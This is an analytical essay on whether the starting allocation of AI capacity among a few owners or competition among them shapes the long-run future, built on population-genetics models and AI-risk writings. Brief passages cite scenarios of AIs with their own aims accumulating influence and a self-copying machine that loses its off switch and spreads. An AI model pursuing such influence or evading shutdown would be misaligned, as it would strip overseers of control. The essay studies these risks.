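# Who First Controls AI or How Its Owners Compete: Which Decides More When Chance Outweighs Selection

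## The question and the ideas it rests on

Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what will shape a world in which AI systems do most of the work. Some emphasize who controls the AI when that world begins and what those owners want. Others emphasize competition among the owners, which they expect to erode good intentions or push aside the people who have them. Both groups can grant that AI systems obey their owners, and a simplified case built on that assumption shows where they disagree.

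### Ten owners

Suppose ten owners hold nearly all of the world's AI capacity in equal shares. An owner is a person, company or state whose instructions AI systems carry out. AI capacity is the computing power, models and machines that let an owner use AI to do work. The AIs faithfully do what their owners want, and the owners rarely die or go bankrupt. Six owners want to give most of what their machines produce to the public. The other four want to keep it and build more machines. What decides how people live a century later?

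The starting allocation is how AI capacity is divided among owners when AI begins to do most of the work that matters. Here the six givers start with 60 per cent and the four keepers with 40. Those shares can change through selection, a systematic tendency for owners with certain traits to gain share at the expense of others. For example, the keepers reinvest more in machines, so their holdings may grow faster than the givers' in most years. Shares can also change through drift, which comes from chance and favours neither giving nor keeping as such. An earthquake may flatten one owner's chip plants, or a reckless bet may pay off for another.

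A giver may also tire of giving, or die and leave everything to a daughter who prefers to keep it. Both are cases of value change, because the share is still a tenth but its holder now wants something else.

Competitive pressure is the incentive to act against one's own preferences for fear of losing ground to a rival. A giver who watches the keepers build may cut her gifts although she would rather not. Suppose all six givers cut their gifts to nothing and build as fast as the keepers. Each owner's share in year 100 is then the same as at the start. Selection has had no effect, but the public receives no gifts. So proving that selection among owners is weak would not prove that competition among them is harmless.

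Biologists use "drift" to mean chance changes in how common a type is, and that sense fits the ten owners. Drift changes their shares, while a change in what an owner wants is value change, whatever its cause. Much of the writing on AI and society uses the word differently. In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson warns of "cultural drift", by which he means norms moving away from what helps a society survive, sometimes at random and sometimes in a predictable direction, such as towards more leisure and less work. Others write of institutions drifting away from human interests.

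The number ten is invented but not far-fetched. According to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The figure is an estimate, because the dataset does not cover every chip. It also counts chips by owner, and the owner may not be the one who instructs the AI running on them, since cloud companies rent out their machines. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The degree of concentration therefore depends on whether one counts the owners of computing power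 or its users, and both groups' shares have changed over time.

### Obedient machines and lost influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that obedient AI would not solve most of the problem. They claim that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well now both because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need people. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and workers spend their wages on what firms sell. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. When AI does the work instead, firms and governments lose a reason to care whether people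 are thriving. States that live on oil revenue are a comparable case, since they depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Firms that insist on close human oversight would also fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, and governments would face the same pressure from rival governments. All this could happen even if every AI followed its instructions, so Kulveit and colleagues consider aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient". They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

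In the ten-owner case, the first half of this argument is easy to establish. No owner needs the public's work any more, so whatever the givers provide is a gift they can stop giving. Obedience guarantees only that AIs follow instructions, whether a giver tells hers to build hospitals or a keeper tells his to build more data centres. Which instruction shapes more of the world depends on how much capacity each owner has, and on whether the giver still wants hospitals, or still dares to build them, fifty years later.

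The second half is harder to apply to the ten-owner case. Kulveit and colleagues think it possible that humans lose power altogether, partly because AI labour may become too fast and too large for anyone to oversee. But if AIs do what their owners want, the owners collect the proceeds and can spend them as they please, so power is concentrated among a few humans rather than lost by all of them. The ten-owner case assumes obedience, so it does not address the worry about oversight. The claim about pressure to hand decisions to machines still applies to the owners: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This is a claim about selection, and it holds only if displacement happens often enough, and happens because owners resist rather than by chance.

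### Why selection may be weak when owners are few and lasting

The hypothesis to test is that selection does not outweigh chance among a few long-lived owners of AI. Some respectable reasoning supports it, but it has not been established.

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, responded to a prediction that natural selection would continue wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. He asked how much selection there would be. In each round, the average of a trait shifts by its covariance with relative success, that is, by how far those who have more of it also leave more successors. One round shifts the average only a little, so for the shifts to add up, the same trait must remain an advantage, successors must closely resemble their predecessors, and much of the population must be replaced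 many times. A gene that confers a 3 per cent advantage can meet these conditions for the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for it to spread. Companies meet them poorly, partly because much of a company's character comes from the people at the top, so a spin-off may have little in common with its parent. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but he regards this as a one-time filter that explains little of what the survivors are like.

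Selection has even fewer opportunities to act among the ten owners. If each lasts fifty years on average, there will be about twenty replacements in a century, and a keeper's successor may not be a keeper.

Chance also has a larger effect when numbers are small. According to *Evolution is sampling error*, an essay on population genetics, ten coin tosses miss the expected five heads by a fifth or more over 75 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a hundred tosses. Similarly, a trait that helps its holders on average may still lose out when only ten holders exist. A common rule of thumb in population genetics is that chance outweighs any advantage smaller than one divided by the population's size, which for ten owners would be 10 per cent per round of replacement.

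An owner can also gain share without replacing anyone, by growing faster, and here the supposition is less secure. If the keepers' holdings outgrow the givers' by 1 per cent a year, then after a century they have grown about 2.7 times as much, and the keepers' joint share has risen from 40 to 64 per cent without a single bankruptcy. If luck also moves each owner's holdings up or down by about 10 per cent a year, independently of the others, then over a century it commonly leaves an owner 2.7 times larger or smaller than steady growth alone would have. This effect is as large as the keepers' whole advantage, so a giver may well end up with the largest holdings. Over a thousand years the same giver should expect to lose, because the effect of a steady advantage grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root. These numbers are illustrative, but they show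 that over a long enough period, even long-lived owners are not protected from a small, persistent difference in growth.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a related objection. The essay gives the conditions for evolving something complex, but a single round of selection can matter enormously without producing anything complex. The commenter's example was a population of self-copying machines in which one machine loses its off switch, and its descendants spread while the rest do not. Among ten owners, the equivalent would be one who is ready to seize the others' capacity by force and turns out to be able to, which would need to happen only once.

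The final shares would also not show which process had been at work. Since the 1950s biologists have argued over whether selection or drift explains why the shells of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* are mostly pink in some populations and mostly yellow or brown in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* reports a proposal by the philosopher Millstein for distinguishing the two. In selection, heritable physical differences cause some individuals to reproduce more than others; in drift, such differences do not affect who reproduces. Either process can produce the same result, and an improbable result of selection is still a result of selection. Someone who saw the keepers with 64 per cent after a century could not tell from that figure alone whether keeping had helped them or they had been lucky. Biologists can at least compare many populations of snails, but the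 world will have only one set of first owners.

Hanson's account of cultures offers a historical parallel. Three hundred years ago, he writes, hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures faced war, famine and disease, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that went wrong. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single dominant elite culture, and cultures "hardly ever die anymore". His account is a sketch and doesn't count how often cultures used to die, but it fits the supposition that a few large, secure units undergo little selection. Hanson thinks that norms have drifted rather than stayed the same, because nothing disciplines them. If he is right, weak selection would protect the givers from being squeezed out by the keepers but would not keep them giving. He makes an exception for technology and business methods, which individuals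 can change easily and which improve at record rates. Ten owners could likewise copy one another's methods without any of them failing, and the methods' effects on the public would then spread too.

### What "decisive" can mean

People who call the starting allocation decisive may mean one of two things. They may mean that it fixes the result. If no owner can take capacity from another, all grow at the same rate, and none changes its mind or gives way to pressure, then by year 100 the world has more AI capacity, but 60 per cent of it still works for the public, just as it did at the start. Or they may mean that it fixes the odds. If shares change by luck alone until one owner holds everything, the chance that this owner is a giver equals the givers' starting share. The givers win in 60 histories out of 100, and in the other 40 a keeper ends up with everything.

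The difference matters to anyone who might act. On the first meaning, moving one keeper's tenth to a giver would secure another tenth of the future for the public. On the second, it would raise the public's chance of getting everything from 60 to 70 per cent, leaving a 30 per cent chance of nothing. A cautious person could much prefer the first. The fall of a front-runner is also strong evidence against a fixed result, but hardly any evidence against fixed odds.

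A lever is something people can deliberately change that alters the long-run outcome, and one lever is stronger than another if a comparable effort changes the outcome more. The starting allocation might settle everything and still be a weak lever, because by the time anyone tries to alter it, the ten owners are already in place and don't want to give up their shares. Suppose, though, that one campaign could transfer a single tenth from a keeper to a giver, and that another of about the same cost could get all ten owners to agree to give away a third of their output. The agreement would bind the keepers too, and the givers would no longer have to fear falling behind, but it would have to hold even after one owner cheats. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule limiting AI's influence sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and that such a rule works much less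 well unless most countries adopt it. The transfer needs no such policing, but it lasts only as long as the new owner stays generous. Either change may come too late if the world has passed a point of lock-in, after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

There are two positions on these questions. One is that the first owners' values decide the outcome, because owners who want different things can mostly use the same means to keep their share. People who hold this view call that premise the strategy-stealing assumption, and they care most about who holds AI capacity at the start. The other position is that competition decides the outcome. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values, which are only about growing and consuming resources as fast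 as possible. The talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) discusses the fear that AIs able to copy themselves quickly will compete so hard that nothing is left over for any value except survival. The researcher Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. People who expect such a future want to change the terms on which owners compete.

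## What a simple model says about starting shares

Part of the disagreement between these two positions is about how large an advantage must be, and how many owners there must be, before competition matters more than the owners' starting shares. Population geneticists worked out the arithmetic for a version of this question more than sixty years ago, when they asked whether a new gene would spread through a population or vanish. They also had to weigh a steady advantage against luck, and their simplest model applies to owners of AI with little change.

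### One block at a time

The Australian population geneticist P. A. P. Moran introduced the model, which biologists call the Moran process, in 1958. It describes a population of fixed size with two types of individuals, where births and deaths happen one at a time. Researchers have since applied similar models to monopolies, voting preferences and the spread of ideas, according to *Phase Transitions of the Moran Process and Algorithmic Consequences* (2018).

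Applied here, the model divides the world's AI capacity into N equal blocks. Owners with values A hold i of the blocks, and owners with values B hold the rest. At each event, one block, picked at random, changes hands. A second random draw decides who gets it, with each block already held by an A-owner counting r times as much as a block held by a B-owner. At r = 1.1, an A-owner is 10 per cent more likely to gain the block than a B-owner of the same size, and at r = 1 neither has an edge. The events continue until one kind of owner holds all N blocks. That outcome is permanent because owners in the model never change their values.

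Suppose A holds three blocks of ten and r is 1. A gains a block when the second draw picks A (3 chances in 10) and the block on offer was B's (7 in 10), so A gains in 21 per cent of events. B gains from A in another 21 per cent, and in the remaining 58 per cent the block stays with the same kind of owner. At r = 1.1, A gains in 22.4 per cent of events and loses in 20.4 per cent, a ratio of 1.1. Chakraborty (2026) shows in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* that this ratio is the same however many blocks A holds.

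Biologists call the chance that a type ends up with everything its fixation probability. The formula for it follows from one observation: A's chance of winning now must equal the average of its chances after the next event. Working that through, each further block adds 1/r times as much to A's chance as the block before it did. Over all N blocks the additions must sum to 1, since owners who hold everything have already won. Adding up the first i of them gives

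$$\text{chance that A ends with everything} = \frac{1 - r^{-i}}{1 - r^{-N}}$$

When r = 1 every block adds the same amount, and the chance is simply i/N.

### Why a fair contest turns shares into odds

In the model without an edge, A starts with three of the ten blocks and has exactly a 30 per cent chance of taking everything. Nowak (2006), in *Finite Populations*, explains this through ancestry. Eventually the whole population descends from one original individual, and if nobody has an advantage, each original individual is equally likely to be that ancestor. Similarly, the last winner's holdings can all be traced back through every change of hands to one of the ten original blocks. Each block is equally likely to be that one, and A held three of them.

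Averaging over many possible histories gives the same answer. When A is as likely to gain as to lose at every event, its average share stays at 30 per cent. *Structural Drift* describes this for genes, where the expected number of copies of one kind never changes, but chance pushes each population towards having only that kind or none of it. If every history ends with A at 0 or 100 per cent and the average is 30, then A must end at 100 per cent in 30 of every 100 histories.

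Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, reached the same result by treating the share as continuously varying. He also let the advantage vary at random from one generation to the next. If the advantage averages zero, his formula still gives a chance of taking over equal to the starting share. The odds could therefore be the same whether circumstances favour generous owners in some decades and acquisitive ones in others, or never favour either.

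A minority is still not protected in the model, because luck alone eventually eliminates one of the two kinds of owner, even when neither has an edge. When competition favours neither kind, a share of the capacity gives its owners a chance of ending up with all of it and a risk of ending up with none.

### What an edge is worth

If A has a 10 per cent advantage in each exchange and starts with 30 per cent of the capacity, its chance of ending with everything depends on how many blocks the capacity is divided into. The advantage raises that chance from 30 to about 40 per cent with ten blocks, and to 94 per cent with a hundred. With more blocks, either side must win many more exchanges to eliminate the other, and over a longer contest luck evens out while the advantage accumulates.

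A handicap works the same way in reverse. A has a 10 per cent handicap if B-owners are 1.1 times as likely to gain as A-owners of the same size, which makes r equal to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If A starts with 90 per cent of the capacity, it still wins about 85 per cent of the time when there are ten blocks, but only 39 per cent of the time when there are a hundred.

This result follows from B's starting position of ten blocks and a 10 per cent edge. For a favoured type, the formula is close to 1 − r^−i when N is large, so B's chances depend on how many blocks it has and hardly at all on its share of the total. Ten blocks give it a 61 per cent chance whether the total is a hundred or a thousand. A small minority with an edge mainly has to survive the early period, when bad luck could wipe it out, and with ten blocks it usually does.

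An aggressive owner that starts with one block and a modest edge usually fails to take over. Nowak calculates that in a population of 100, a single newcomer with a 10 per cent advantage takes over only 9 per cent of the time, and one that reproduces twice as fast as everyone else still fails half the time. A newcomer with a 10 per cent disadvantage would have to appear about 235,000 times to have an even chance of succeeding once. Several aggressive owners in succession have better odds than one. By Nowak's calculation, if seven newcomers with the 10 per cent advantage each try separately, there is about an even chance that one takes over.

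In all of these cases, the outcome depends only on the starting share and on the number of blocks multiplied by the size of the edge. *fixation of new alleles* presents Kimura's formula in terms of these two quantities. With ten blocks and a 10 per cent edge, the product is 1, which is the border between chance and selection under the rule of thumb. A's odds there still depend mostly on its starting share, but the edge shifts them by ten percentage points.

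### More capacity or fairer terms

Suppose A starts with 30 per cent of the capacity and has a handicap. Someone could help A by giving it an extra tenth of all the capacity, or by removing the handicap and leaving its share alone. The table shows A's chance of ending with all the capacity in each case, for different numbers of blocks and sizes of handicap.

| Blocks | Rivals' edge over A | A's chance, no help | With a tenth more of all capacity | With the handicap removed |
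|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 29% | 39% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 20% | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.12% | 0.32% | 30% |

With ten blocks and a 10 per cent handicap, one more block helps A almost as much as fair terms would. The extra block raises A's chance from 21 to 29 per cent, and fair terms raise it to 30. The same is true for the six givers out of ten owners. Against keepers with a 10 per cent edge, their chance is 48 per cent, and either a seventh block or removing the handicap would raise it to about 60.

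With a hundred blocks and the same handicap, extra capacity barely improves A's chance. Transferring ten more blocks to A raises it only from 0.12 to 0.32 per cent, whereas removing the handicap raises it to 30 per cent.

When the handicap shrinks to 1 per cent and there are ten blocks, the order reverses, with an extra block adding ten points to A's chance and fair terms adding one. So who starts with the capacity matters most when there are few blocks and the edge is small. Having few blocks is not enough if one kind of owner is twice as likely as the other to gain in each exchange, because A's chance is then below 1 per cent with ten blocks, and an extra block still leaves it low. Nor does a large number of blocks by itself make the starting allocation unimportant, because a hundred blocks with a 1 per cent edge give almost exactly the same odds as ten blocks with a 10 per cent edge.

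These figures measure what each change would gain, not how much effort it would take. Transferring a tenth of the world's AI capacity may be far harder, or far easier, than equalising the terms on which owners compete. The table does show how large a difference in effort would reverse the ranking. With ten blocks and a 10 per cent handicap, almost any difference would reverse it. With a hundred blocks, each step of the transfer would have to take less than a hundredth of the effort of a step towards equal terms, and A would have to be given most of the blocks to gain as much as it would from fair terms.

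If givers are losing ground because they give, a rule that makes every owner give would remove the handicap without changing the givers. If the givers stopped giving instead, their odds would improve just as much. The formula treats both cases the same because it tracks who holds the blocks, not what they do with them, so the model leaves out competitive pressure.

### How long it takes

Fixation probabilities describe the final outcome, which may take a long time to arrive. One way to measure the pace is to track diversity, the chance that two blocks picked at random belong to different kinds of owner. If three blocks in ten start as A-blocks, diversity starts at 42 per cent. When neither side has an edge, the transition probabilities in Chakraborty's notes imply that average diversity shrinks by 2/N² at each change of hands, which is 2 per cent for ten blocks. At that rate it halves after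 about 34 changes of hands. One kind of owner ends up with everything after 56 on average.

Both counts include events in which a block passes from one A-owner to another. If each of the ten owners lasts fifty years on average, an event happens about once every five years, so diversity takes about 170 years to halve and the contest takes about 280 years to finish.

Over a decade, with two events, A has a 92 per cent chance of still having two, three or four blocks, so for practical purposes the starting shares persist. Over a century, with twenty events, the mix among the ten owners can change a lot even without selection. There is about a 24 per cent chance that one kind of owner has already taken everything, and A's share typically ends up about 26 percentage points from where it began.

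Selection is slower than the table suggests. Over that same century, a 10 per cent edge raises A's expected share from 30 per cent to only about 33 or 34 per cent, which would be hard to see against swings of 26 points. With a hundred blocks, each changing hands every fifty years, the expected gain is still about four points, while luck typically moves the share by nine.

The effect of a handicap depends on how quickly capacity changes hands. A round is as many events as there are blocks, so each block changes hands once per round on average. With a hundred blocks and a 10 per cent handicap, an A that starts at 90 per cent falls to half in about 23 rounds, leaving luck aside. If a round takes fifty years, that is more than a thousand years. If a round takes two years, it is less than fifty, and A has about 7 per cent left after a century. The same handicap can be negligible or overwhelming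 within a human lifetime, depending on whether the blocks stand for lasting dynasties or for equipment and contracts that owners constantly replace and renew.

The time estimates are less reliable than the odds. Molina and Earn (2017) point out in *On selection in finite populations* that other models of drift can give very different times to the finish, even when they match a standard model in the average and spread of each step, while the odds of each outcome hold under weaker assumptions. Moran found that even his own model and Sewall Wright's older one differ by a factor of two in how fast a population becomes uniform. The table uses the odds to rank the levers, so its ranking is more reliable than any claim about how many centuries the process takes.

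### When owners change their minds

So far every A-block has kept A's values until an owner of the other kind took it. Suppose instead that each year the values governing 2 per cent of capacity are replaced, because an owner has reconsidered or died, and that the new values are drawn at random from those of people in a position to own AI. If 40 per cent of such people would be givers, a world with 60 per cent of its capacity in givers' hands starts 20 percentage points above the share where it would otherwise settle.

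The givers' head start shrinks by 2 per cent a year. After about 34 years half of it is gone and they hold 50 per cent. After a century they are less than 3 points above the 40 per cent they would have reached anyway. (The 34 changes of hands above match this number only because both quantities shrink by 2 per cent at each step, which is a year here and a change of hands there.) The extra tenth of capacity that a campaign might win for the givers fades at the same rate, from ten points to five after 34 years and to little more than one after a hundred.

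A rate of 2 per cent a year is not especially high. It results when each owner lasts fifty years and successors are no more likely than anyone else to share their predecessors' values. The ten-owner case with unfaithful heirs therefore loses its head start about five times as fast as the lottery halves its diversity. The original model applies only if nearly all successors inherit the values of the owner they took over from or copied.

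A change of values when a block changes hands is like a mutation in biology, where an offspring's type differs from its parent's. *Quantifying the impact of a periodic presence of antimicrobial on resistance evolution* (2018) explains that one can ignore mutation while a type is taking over only if new mutations are rare enough that the takeover finishes long before the next one arrives. With ten blocks and no edge for any of them, if one change of hands in five brings in freshly drawn values, those new values erode a head start as fast as chance erodes diversity. Value change can be ignored only if its rate is far below one in five.

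Value change also removes the permanent outcome in which one owner holds everything. Moran's original paper derived the long-run spread of outcomes when genes mutate in both directions. In the owners' version, that spread does not depend on the starting share, and its average is set by the rates at which people take up and abandon each set of values. If 3 per cent of givers turned into keepers each year and 1 per cent of keepers into givers, the givers' average share would tend to 25 per cent whatever it had been at the start, and half of any gap would be gone in 17 years.

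Even after a complete takeover, the winner's values could be replaced, and concentrating capacity in fewer hands would not by itself make them last longer. Nowak, following Kimura, shows that when no type has an advantage, new types replace the established one at a rate equal to the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. More owners produce more newcomers with new values, but each newcomer has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over, and the two effects cancel. If one successor in a hundred arrived with new values, the values in charge would be replaced about once in a hundred generations of owners, whether there were ten owners or a thousand.

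Owners' values might change much more slowly than 2 per cent a year, since AI might help owners and their successors hold on to what they want. The arithmetic shows that the rate of change matters at least as much as who is ahead.

### Where the model misleads

The number of blocks, N, is the most important quantity in the table and also the hardest to estimate. A block is whatever amount of capacity changes hands at once, so N need not equal the number of owners. Ten owners with a hundred data centres each amount to ten blocks if capacity moves only when a whole company fails or changes control. If they lose and gain data centres one at a time, and the edge applies each time, they are closer to a thousand blocks, and a 10 per cent edge will decide the outcome. Five companies owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that does not mean selection among them is weak. It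 would help more to know how much of their capacity moves in a typical shift, and how independent the shifts are of one another.

The model draws each event separately, so luck averages out when there are many blocks. Luck that strikes every owner of a kind together, such as a crash that ruins all the keepers at once, does not average out, however many keepers there are. Kimura examined this case by letting a gene's advantage vary at random around a positive average. If the variance of the advantage is more than twice its average, a favoured gene can disappear even from a very large population. In his example, a gene that starts at 1 per cent, with an average advantage one-tenth the size of the variance, takes over only about 3 per cent of the time. The rows for a hundred blocks therefore overstate the power of selection if owners of the same kind gain and lose together.

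Real owners also differ in size, and some can take capacity only from certain others. A company cannot buy a foreign state's data centres just because it would run them better. Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, placed individuals on networks and let each one replace only its neighbours. A newcomer's odds of taking over match the ordinary Moran process on any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but not on others. In a star of four, where three outer members connect only to a centre, a favoured newcomer is more likely to take over than in open competition and a disfavoured one is less likely to, but takeover takes longer. When neither type had an advantage, takeover was slower on every other network of four than on the fully connected one. A world divided into blocs could thus amplify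 the effect of an advantage and also delay it.

An owner's edge may change with its share, because owners copy one another and a large owner may gain from scale in ways a small one cannot. *Moran Process*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a reading group of four students who cite either a standard textbook or a new preprint, where each choice becomes more attractive as more people make it. A lone supporter of the preprint converts the whole group with probability 2/9, slightly below the 1/4 expected from chance alone. Two supporters do so with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 by chance. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* reports that genes whose advantage grows with their share also start with lower odds, and that they take longer to spread. If scale helps in AI as it does in these examples, a head start is worth more than i/N, and the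 starting allocation matters more than the neutral model implies. If smaller owners band together against the leader, a head start is worth less than i/N.

The model also keeps N fixed, although AI capacity is widely expected to grow. Growth favours selection, because fewer holders of a useful trait disappear by chance when the whole population is expanding. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* gives a formula by the biologists Otto and Whitlock for this case. It implies that a newcomer with a 5 per cent advantage takes over about 10 per cent of the time in a large population of constant size, and about 20 per cent of the time in one growing by 5 per cent a generation towards a hundred times its original size. A lone owner with an edge would therefore be more likely to succeed in an expanding AI economy than in a static one.

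Owners can also do things that genes cannot. Three givers facing seven keepers could offer to stop competing if the keepers guaranteed them 30 per cent of the output permanently. In a neutral contest, that share is worth exactly as much on average as the givers' 30 per cent chance of ending up with everything, and a cautious owner on either side would prefer the guarantee. The bargain would have to hold even after one party became strong enough to break it, and the model does not include promises. A merger between a giver and a keeper might also create a company that does some giving and some keeping, which the model cannot represent because each block must be A or B.

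The biggest difficulty in comparing the levers is that owners can change r. The model treats the starting allocation and the terms of competition as independent, but the owners who begin with most of the capacity are likely to have the most influence over taxes, merger rules and access to chips. If they use it to protect their position, a transfer of capacity at the start would change the terms too, and would be worth more than the extra block in the table. If governments set the terms independently of the owners, the table's comparison holds.

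## The case that the first owners' values decide the outcome

In the model, the ranking of levers depended on how large an edge one kind of owner has over the other. People who think the first owners' values decide the outcome mostly believe that this edge is close to zero whatever the owners want. They think a generous owner can do almost anything useful that an acquisitive one can, and be generous afterwards. If they are right, the starting shares carry through to the outcome, as they do in the model when r is 1.

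### Copying what works

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave this belief its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a world in which AI systems with their own aims control 1 per cent of all resources and humans control the other 99 per cent, and asks whether humans can expect at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources to serve human purposes in the end. They can if, for every strategy that would bring those AIs long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one. The humans' influence has to be flexible, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run and must be able to decide later how to use it.

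The strategy-stealing assumption looks safe for making money. An obedient AI can follow the same business plan as a disobedient one, and the only difference is who receives the profits. "Stealing" is a game theory term for using a strategy that the other player could have used, so it doesn't require spying. Christiano told a commenter that he pictures the humans' AI finding its plans by the same procedure that the other AI used to find its own.

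The same reasoning applies to the ten owners, though they compete with one another rather than with disobedient machines. If keepers gain ground by putting every spare resource into new machines, a giver can do the same and start giving once the contest is settled. The drawback is that people living now get nothing from her until then.

### The symmetry argument

The arithmetic behind the 99 per cent comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. She considers games in which the players divide a fixed total and no one's share can be negative. The games are also symmetric: if two players swapped actions, their winnings would swap too.

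Suppose nine players are on one side and one is on the other. Each of the nine can use the lone player's strategy, choosing actions with the same probabilities, without coordinating with the others. By symmetry, each of the ten then expects a tenth of the total, so the nine together expect nine-tenths. In general, Taylor proves that a side with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least that fraction on average, whatever the unknown facts about the world turn out to be.

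The result is weaker for narrow majorities. Six givers facing four keepers can form only one group of four to mirror the keepers, with two givers left over, so Taylor's proof guarantees them half the total, not 60 per cent. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that this guarantee cannot be improved, because in some symmetric games a side with just under two-thirds of the players gets no more than half. Minorities are guaranteed nothing. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks a number and only those who picked the most popular number get a share. A majority that agrees on a random number takes almost everything, because outsiders can only guess which one it chose.

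Her theorem also concerns average shares, so even when its conditions hold, it supports the claim that the starting allocation sets the odds but doesn't settle whether that allocation determines the result.

Taylor herself saw a difficulty in applying the theorem to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on facts about the actor, such as location. A landlocked country cannot copy a rival's shipping strategy move for move. It would have to copy how the rival turns circumstances into a plan, and Taylor thought it was not obvious how to identify that.

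Christiano therefore admits that he has no clean argument for the wider claim, and offers a picture instead. The long-run outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are physically possible. What is possible depends mostly on distant stars, which nobody alive can affect. Settling space sooner would add resources, but present decisions might bring the date forward by decades, which is little compared with the millions of millennia that astronomical events take. He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually, since otherwise some change would remain that everyone would welcome. He concludes that, short of causing extinction, people today mostly affect "the relative weights of different possible preferences". On this view, the 60/40 split in the ten-owner case would matter more than anything else anyone could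 settle at the start.

Some strategies, such as preferring to deal with like-minded people, work better for owners who have more allies. The six givers therefore gain more by copying this habit from the four keepers than the keepers would by copying it from the givers.

### Where owners cannot copy one another

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. He considers AI alignment the most important, because people who cannot make an AI do what they want cannot use it to match anyone's strategy. The ten-owner case removes this problem by supposing that every AI obeys. That makes it more favourable to the assumption than the world he was writing about, though several of the other failures could still occur.

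Some ideologies are easier to spread than others. Christiano suggests that people might adopt a simple one, such as making the universe as complex as possible, more readily than a subtle one. Supporters of the simple ideology could then win converts by a method that others cannot copy. If ten owners held equal shares of the world's AI capacity, converting one would redirect a tenth of it without any capacity changing hands. Christiano only partly answers this concern. He doesn't regard every change of mind as a loss, because he endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, which have shaped his own views. He would be less tolerant if someone had used brute-force search to find an argument that worked.

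If an owner's AI does whatever she wants, a rival can also gain control of it by changing what she wants. She could protect herself by talking to people only under tight controls, but Christiano doubts that humans would accept that restriction.

Simple aims also make cooperation easier. Two keepers who want as many machines as possible can pool their capacity without arguing about its use, while two givers may disagree about whether hospitals come before forests. In Christiano's version, the AIs holding 1 per cent form one efficient coalition, and the humans fail to form 99 coalitions to match it. He thinks people who want flexible influence have good enough remedies. They could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of them, which leaves everyone's average influence unchanged. They could also divide the proceeds, or leave certain decisions to a vote or a trusted third party.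 The writer Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with emphasising both this problem and the one about persuasion, answered that coordination could be hard, especially across cosmic distances.

Threats work differently because the total is not fixed. Christiano supposes that 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and that the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The large group can't usefully make the same threat, since it would be putting 99 per cent at risk to frighten people who stand to lose 1 per cent. In Taylor's games nobody can destroy anything, so this situation never arises. Christiano offers no remedy and has no strong view about how severe the problem is, though he can imagine it being "a big deal". The problem may be worse with obedient AI, because an owner could order his systems to carry out the threat whatever happened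 afterwards, and rivals would have reason to believe him.

Owners who don't care whether the world survives have a related advantage, because they can take productive risks that careful owners refuse. Christiano thinks this matters little because it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Few people are trying to, but he doesn't think they are so few that accidents are the larger danger. He adds that this depends on current technology and could change. When Dai pointed out that some people might want to kill everyone, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

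Most owners also want to enjoy some of their wealth now. Christiano supposes that AIs hold 1 per cent of the wealth and spend all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. Humans then spend 9.9 per cent of the total against the AIs' 1 per cent, and the AIs could end up with almost a tenth of the influence. He treats this as a one-time loss, after which the resources people keep for the future hold their share. A majority might even recover the loss by taxing savers.

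Whether the loss happens only once depends on how the owners spend. If a giver sets aside part of her capacity for gifts and reinvests everything the rest earns, the rest grows as fast as the keepers' capacity. If she instead gives away a slice of her whole income every year, she always grows more slowly than the keepers. At a difference of 1 per cent a year, the givers' share falls from 60 per cent to 17 per cent after two centuries. Scruples about how to gain resources are harder to limit to a one-time loss, and Christiano concedes that strong ones probably break the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous".

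He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act on it and then study the exceptions. In a poll attached to the essay, 23 readers estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. Eighteen answered below 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. The voters were self-selected readers of a forum about AI alignment, and some may have been thinking mainly of disobedient AI.

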